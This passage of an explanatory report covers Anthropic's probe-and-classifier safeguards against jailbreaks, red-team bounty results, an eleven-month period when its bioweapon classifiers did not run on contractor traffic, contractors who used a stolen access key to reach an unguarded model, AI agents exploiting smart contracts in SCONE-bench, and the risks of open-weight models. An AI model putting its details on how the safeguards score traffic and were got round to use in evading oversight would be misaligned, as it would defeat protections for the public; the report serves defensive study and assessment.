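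The first stage of the final system is a linear probe that reads activations from the model it guards. Two changes to its training made a large difference. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word couldn't trigger it. They also gave the most weight to tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. A harmful reply often starts harmlessly, and with equal weights the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings just because some of them lead to harmful replies.

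The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the probe gives a score of 3 (probably harmful) and the classifier gives −2 (probably harmless), the final score is 1.65 − 0.90 = 0.75. The probe counts for slightly more, so the classifier needs an opposite score about 1.2 times as large to cancel it out. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic estimates the whole system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

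The second stage still checks only what the probe flags, so an attack that fools the probe gets through. Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's internal activations harder to manipulate than its replies. But in the 2025 post, Cunningham and colleagues had raised the possibility that probes are easier to attack, because they are part of the model under attack. Only attempts to break the system could provide evidence on this.

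### What the red teaming found

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems in similar bounties, each with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got a system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | High-risk flaws | Attack queries | Flaws per 100,000 queries | Compute cost (old system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
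|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate of flaws, but a single flaw is weak evidence that it is better. At the old system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 flaws. If flaws turn up independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. At the two-stage system's rate, the chance would be close to 50%.

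The evidence for exchange classifiers in general is stronger. The three systems that use them had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries combined, less than half the old system's rate. The comparison is still rough, because the systems protected different Claude models during the bounties, and the researchers changed the payments and half the questions partway through.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports, which comes from comparing the new system's 0.05% with the first paper's 0.38%. The earlier figure was an increase in the refusal rate, measured on only 5,000 conversations. The researchers' rebuilt version of the old system refused 0.073% of real traffic, and on that comparison the drop is about a third. Two of the intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. The new system's clearest improvement is that it uses less compute.

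Bounty participants can also miss jailbreaks that better attackers would find. In the bounty for the two-stage system, no participant found a jailbreak that answered every question as fully as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's bounty, at about 1,736 hours, also produced no universal jailbreak, which is encouraging but limited evidence, because participants in the earlier bounty had missed jailbreaks that the outside experts found.

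According to Anthropic, the automated attacker that outdid human testers in 2026 was attacking three generations of the company's production classifiers for biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) concludes from the company's August report that the UK government's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubts that even the institute is close to the limit of what attackers could do.

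### The traffic that no classifier checked

All these figures describe attacks made while a classifier was running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026.

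The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking a biological weapon. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one.

The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It still changed its rating of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its report that month had overlooked these platforms.

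This was a failure of coverage, and a more accurate classifier would not have helped. Suppose 1% of attacks use an unguarded route and the classifiers miss 0.5% of attacks on other routes. About 1.5% of attacks then get through, and even a perfect classifier would reduce that only to 1%. The 128-token bug in the first bounty was a small example of the same problem. Cunningham and colleagues had warned in their 2026 paper that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks.

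A few contractors also found a second way around the classifiers. They exploited a flaw to get an access key, which for about two weeks let them use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. thezvi writes that if someone told him they had got past the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had done it without a jailbreak. Anthropic said the gap on the feedback platforms made it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

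## Smart contract exploits and models with open weights

Anthropic could close the gap on its own feedback platforms, but it can do nothing about a capable model running on someone else's computer. The smart contract study Peng co-authored gives some idea of how much money an unguarded model might be worth to a thief.

### Putting a price on a software flaw

Smart contracts are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger such as Ethereum. People use them to trade and lend cryptocurrency. The code is usually public and no human approves the transactions, so someone who finds a mistake can often take the money directly. In November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error in Balancer, a trading application, to withdraw more than $120 million of other users' funds. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, Schneier (2025) responded to the study by repeating his long-held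 view that smart contracts are a dumb idea, because a human process is itself a security feature.

The same lack of human involvement makes smart contracts convenient for research. Researchers can copy the blockchain onto their own machine, run an attack there and measure how much money it takes. To estimate the financial damage from a flaw in a web browser, they have to guess how many people it would affect and what the repairs would cost.

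Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian were the primary authors of SCONE-bench, a benchmark built on this idea. It contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each one, an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use tools by itself) gets the source code, a local copy of the blockchain and 60 minutes to write a program that takes the contract's money. The agent starts with a million units of the blockchain's currency and succeeds if it finishes with at least 0.1 units more. The researchers left out thefts that relied on deceiving people or stealing passwords, since the agents couldn't attempt those.

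### What the agents took in simulation

Ten models, with eight tries at each contract, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. Some of these hacks may have been in the models' training data, so Xiao and colleagues also counted only the contracts that attackers had exploited after that data ended. There were 34, according to CyberInsider's *AI agents simulate $4.6 million in blockchain exploits, discover two zero-days*. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, worth up to $4.6 million. That is 56%, compared with 51% for the full set, so memorized hacks probably don't explain much of the agents' success.

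Xiao and colleagues prefer to measure exploits in dollars rather than by success rate because attackers care about money. On one contract, both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would count as equally successful, but GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 used the same flaw against more targets and took $3.5 million.

The dollar figures reflect the size of the contracts' balances as well as the agents' skill. The researchers found that the value of an exploit depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on how complex its code was. Two of the 19 contracts account for 92% of the $4.6 million total, and Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million, nearly all of it from one contract. Simulated revenue had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year, but this trend can jump when one model exploits one rich contract.

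The benchmark also spares the agents a search, because every contract in it has a flaw. For a more realistic test, the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, each with at least $1,000 available for trading. Both agents found two previously unknown flaws, together worth $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476:

profit = $3,694 − $3,476 = $218, or $109 per exploit

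Checking a contract cost $1.22 on average, but nearly all of the spending went to contracts where the agent found nothing, so each flaw cost $1,738 to find. Each one brought in $1,847.

This profit is small, and the calculation leaves out the cost of people's time. If each check had cost half as much, the profit would have been $1,956, about nine times the actual figure. Timing also affects the profit. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it in October 2025, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take.

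One flaw let anyone credit themselves with extra tokens, and the other let anyone collect fees meant for someone else. The researchers never attacked a live contract, and they couldn't reach the developers of either flawed contract. A well-meaning hacker rescued the funds at risk from the first flaw. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, an attacker independently used it to take about $1,000.

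### Releasing the benchmark, and the 2026 results

A tool that finds flaws in smart contracts can help thieves as well as developers. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged this but released the benchmark anyway, arguing that attackers already have strong financial reasons to build such tools and that defenders need them to test and fix their contracts before attackers exploit them.

The argument is convincing for the list of contracts, since the hacks were already public. It is weaker for the software that runs the agents, which also works on contracts that nobody has attacked yet. A developer who uses it before launch gains the most, because flaws are easy to fix then. The attacker has the advantage once a contract is in use and its owner doesn't answer messages, as happened with both of the new flaws.

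Anthropic released that software in May 2026 along with results for newer models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) used 12 exploits reported after January 1, 2026, which is after every tested model's training data ends. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The $35 million isn't comparable with the earlier $4.6 million, because the contracts are different and may have held more money. The perfect score shows that this version of the test was too easy to measure how good the model was.

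Xiao and colleagues correctly predicted that the same skills would carry over to other software. On ExploitBench, a test built from 41 repaired flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine in 21 cases. No other model did so even once under the same conditions.

These abilities were one of Anthropic's main reasons for giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders at first. Cheng and colleagues expected comparable models to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

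### What a provider loses when the weights are public

All of Peng's defensive work assumes a hosted model, which users can reach only through the provider's servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, modify them, and run the model without the classifier. Rapid response is also impossible, because the developer can't see attacks on downloaded copies or update their defenses.

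Refusal training stays with the model, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people with the weights can often undo it easily. AISI didn't need to do so in its own tests. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the gap between open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. In October 2026, Barry made a similar comparison for the research group Epoch AI, using only cybersecurity tests, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

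| Measured by | Ability tested | Leading open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

The current gap is thus about three months overall and six to seven months on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity figure predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so it may be out of date. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. All these comparisons use publicly available models, and Raschka notes that the labs may have had stronger private ones earlier.

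Open models are also cheap. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. When the margin is $109 per exploit, savings like these could matter more to a thief than a few months' difference in ability.

### Distillation

American labs blame part of the narrowing gap on distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities but not its separate classifiers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It warned in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that models built this way lack necessary safeguards, and that releasing their weights multiplies the risk.

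Distillation is common practice. LawAI notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that a senior White House official called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The dispute is about how much distillation is done and whether it is permitted. CNAS uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for large-scale extraction through unauthorized access on behalf of a foreign adversary.

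It is also unclear how much of the catching up is due to distillation. Lawfare quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who didn't think the performance of the Chinese model Kimi K3 could "be explained away by distillation". OpenAI would benefit from the opposite conclusion, which makes his doubt more credible.

Better classifiers would not fully solve this problem. In research listed by MATS, Jackson Kaunismaa found that even a well-guarded model's outputs can make an open model more capable of harm.

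### Do hosted safeguards still matter?

AISI argues that safeguards on closed models are useful because the gap before models with open weights catch up gives defenders time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. This helps in cybersecurity, since a company can fix a lot of software in six months. It is harder to see what a country could fix in that time to protect itself from a biological weapon, the kind of threat Anthropic built its classifiers for.

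Open-weight models may be only a short time behind closed models in biology too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both cybersecurity and biology. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks and none of the biology tasks with possible harmful uses.

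Uren (2026), who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argued in June that progress in open models had made the debate over restricting Mythos "moot". He agreed with the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. That seems too strong while open models are still several months behind. But a safeguard on a closed model loses value as open models catch up, because a determined attacker can switch to one.

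Many people won't switch, though. Some misuse is casual, and the largest open models are hard to run at home. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so most people would have to use it through a hosting company, which could add its own guard but isn't required to.

Open weights also have benefits that a hosted model can't match. Despite its warnings, AISI lists private use without sending data to the provider, a stable version that nobody can withdraw, and safety research that requires access to the weights. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), chief technology officer Raffi Krikorian argues for ownership and competition. His examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos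 Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and may draw money away from repairing the systems that attackers target.

In autumn 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had leaked in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable as Mythos and which had been public for over a month with little visible effect. A wave of critical flaws in popular software followed, nicknamed "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument, but admitted that he was nervous about it and that "fine" understated the turbulence ahead.

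A month is too short to settle the question, and outsiders rarely learn which model an attacker used. The evidence on what the model can do is better. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Lambert replies that an exploit is only one step toward harm, because an attacker would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. That is true, but developing the exploit used to be the step that needed the most expertise.

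### Removing dangerous training data

If a developer can't keep a safeguard attached to a model, it can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the model's growing hacking ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its later training. The company removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks. It then tested the model on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux operating system.

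A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing a good one, which is probably why the cuts had so little effect. Filtering may work better in biology or chemistry, where more of the danger lies in specific facts.

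Moonshot's stated aim was to keep its open release from exceeding what available models could already do, which is more modest than making the model harmless. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could already get a slightly better hacking model elsewhere. This supports Moonshot's claim that its release didn't go beyond available models, but it also means that the removal protected few people. Maier adds that outsiders can't check the comparison because the test is internal.

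In the first classifier paper, Sharma and colleagues objected that data filtering is inflexible. A developer that recognizes a danger too late has to retrain the model, and it can't restore the missing knowledge for a vetted scientist. A classifier has neither drawback, so the objection is strong for a hosted model. The classifier's flexibility helps little with an open model, because anyone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out.

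Some researchers instead try to remove knowledge after training, which they call unlearning. The usual methods only hide the knowledge, and a little further training can bring it back. In another study that MATS lists, Adeline Foote and colleagues found that distillation can help. They trained a fresh model on the outputs of one that had "unlearned" something, and it copied that model's behavior without the hidden ability. In small tests on language and arithmetic, models made with a version of this method resisted relearning as well as models retrained on perfectly filtered data, and making them took 60 to 80% as much computation.
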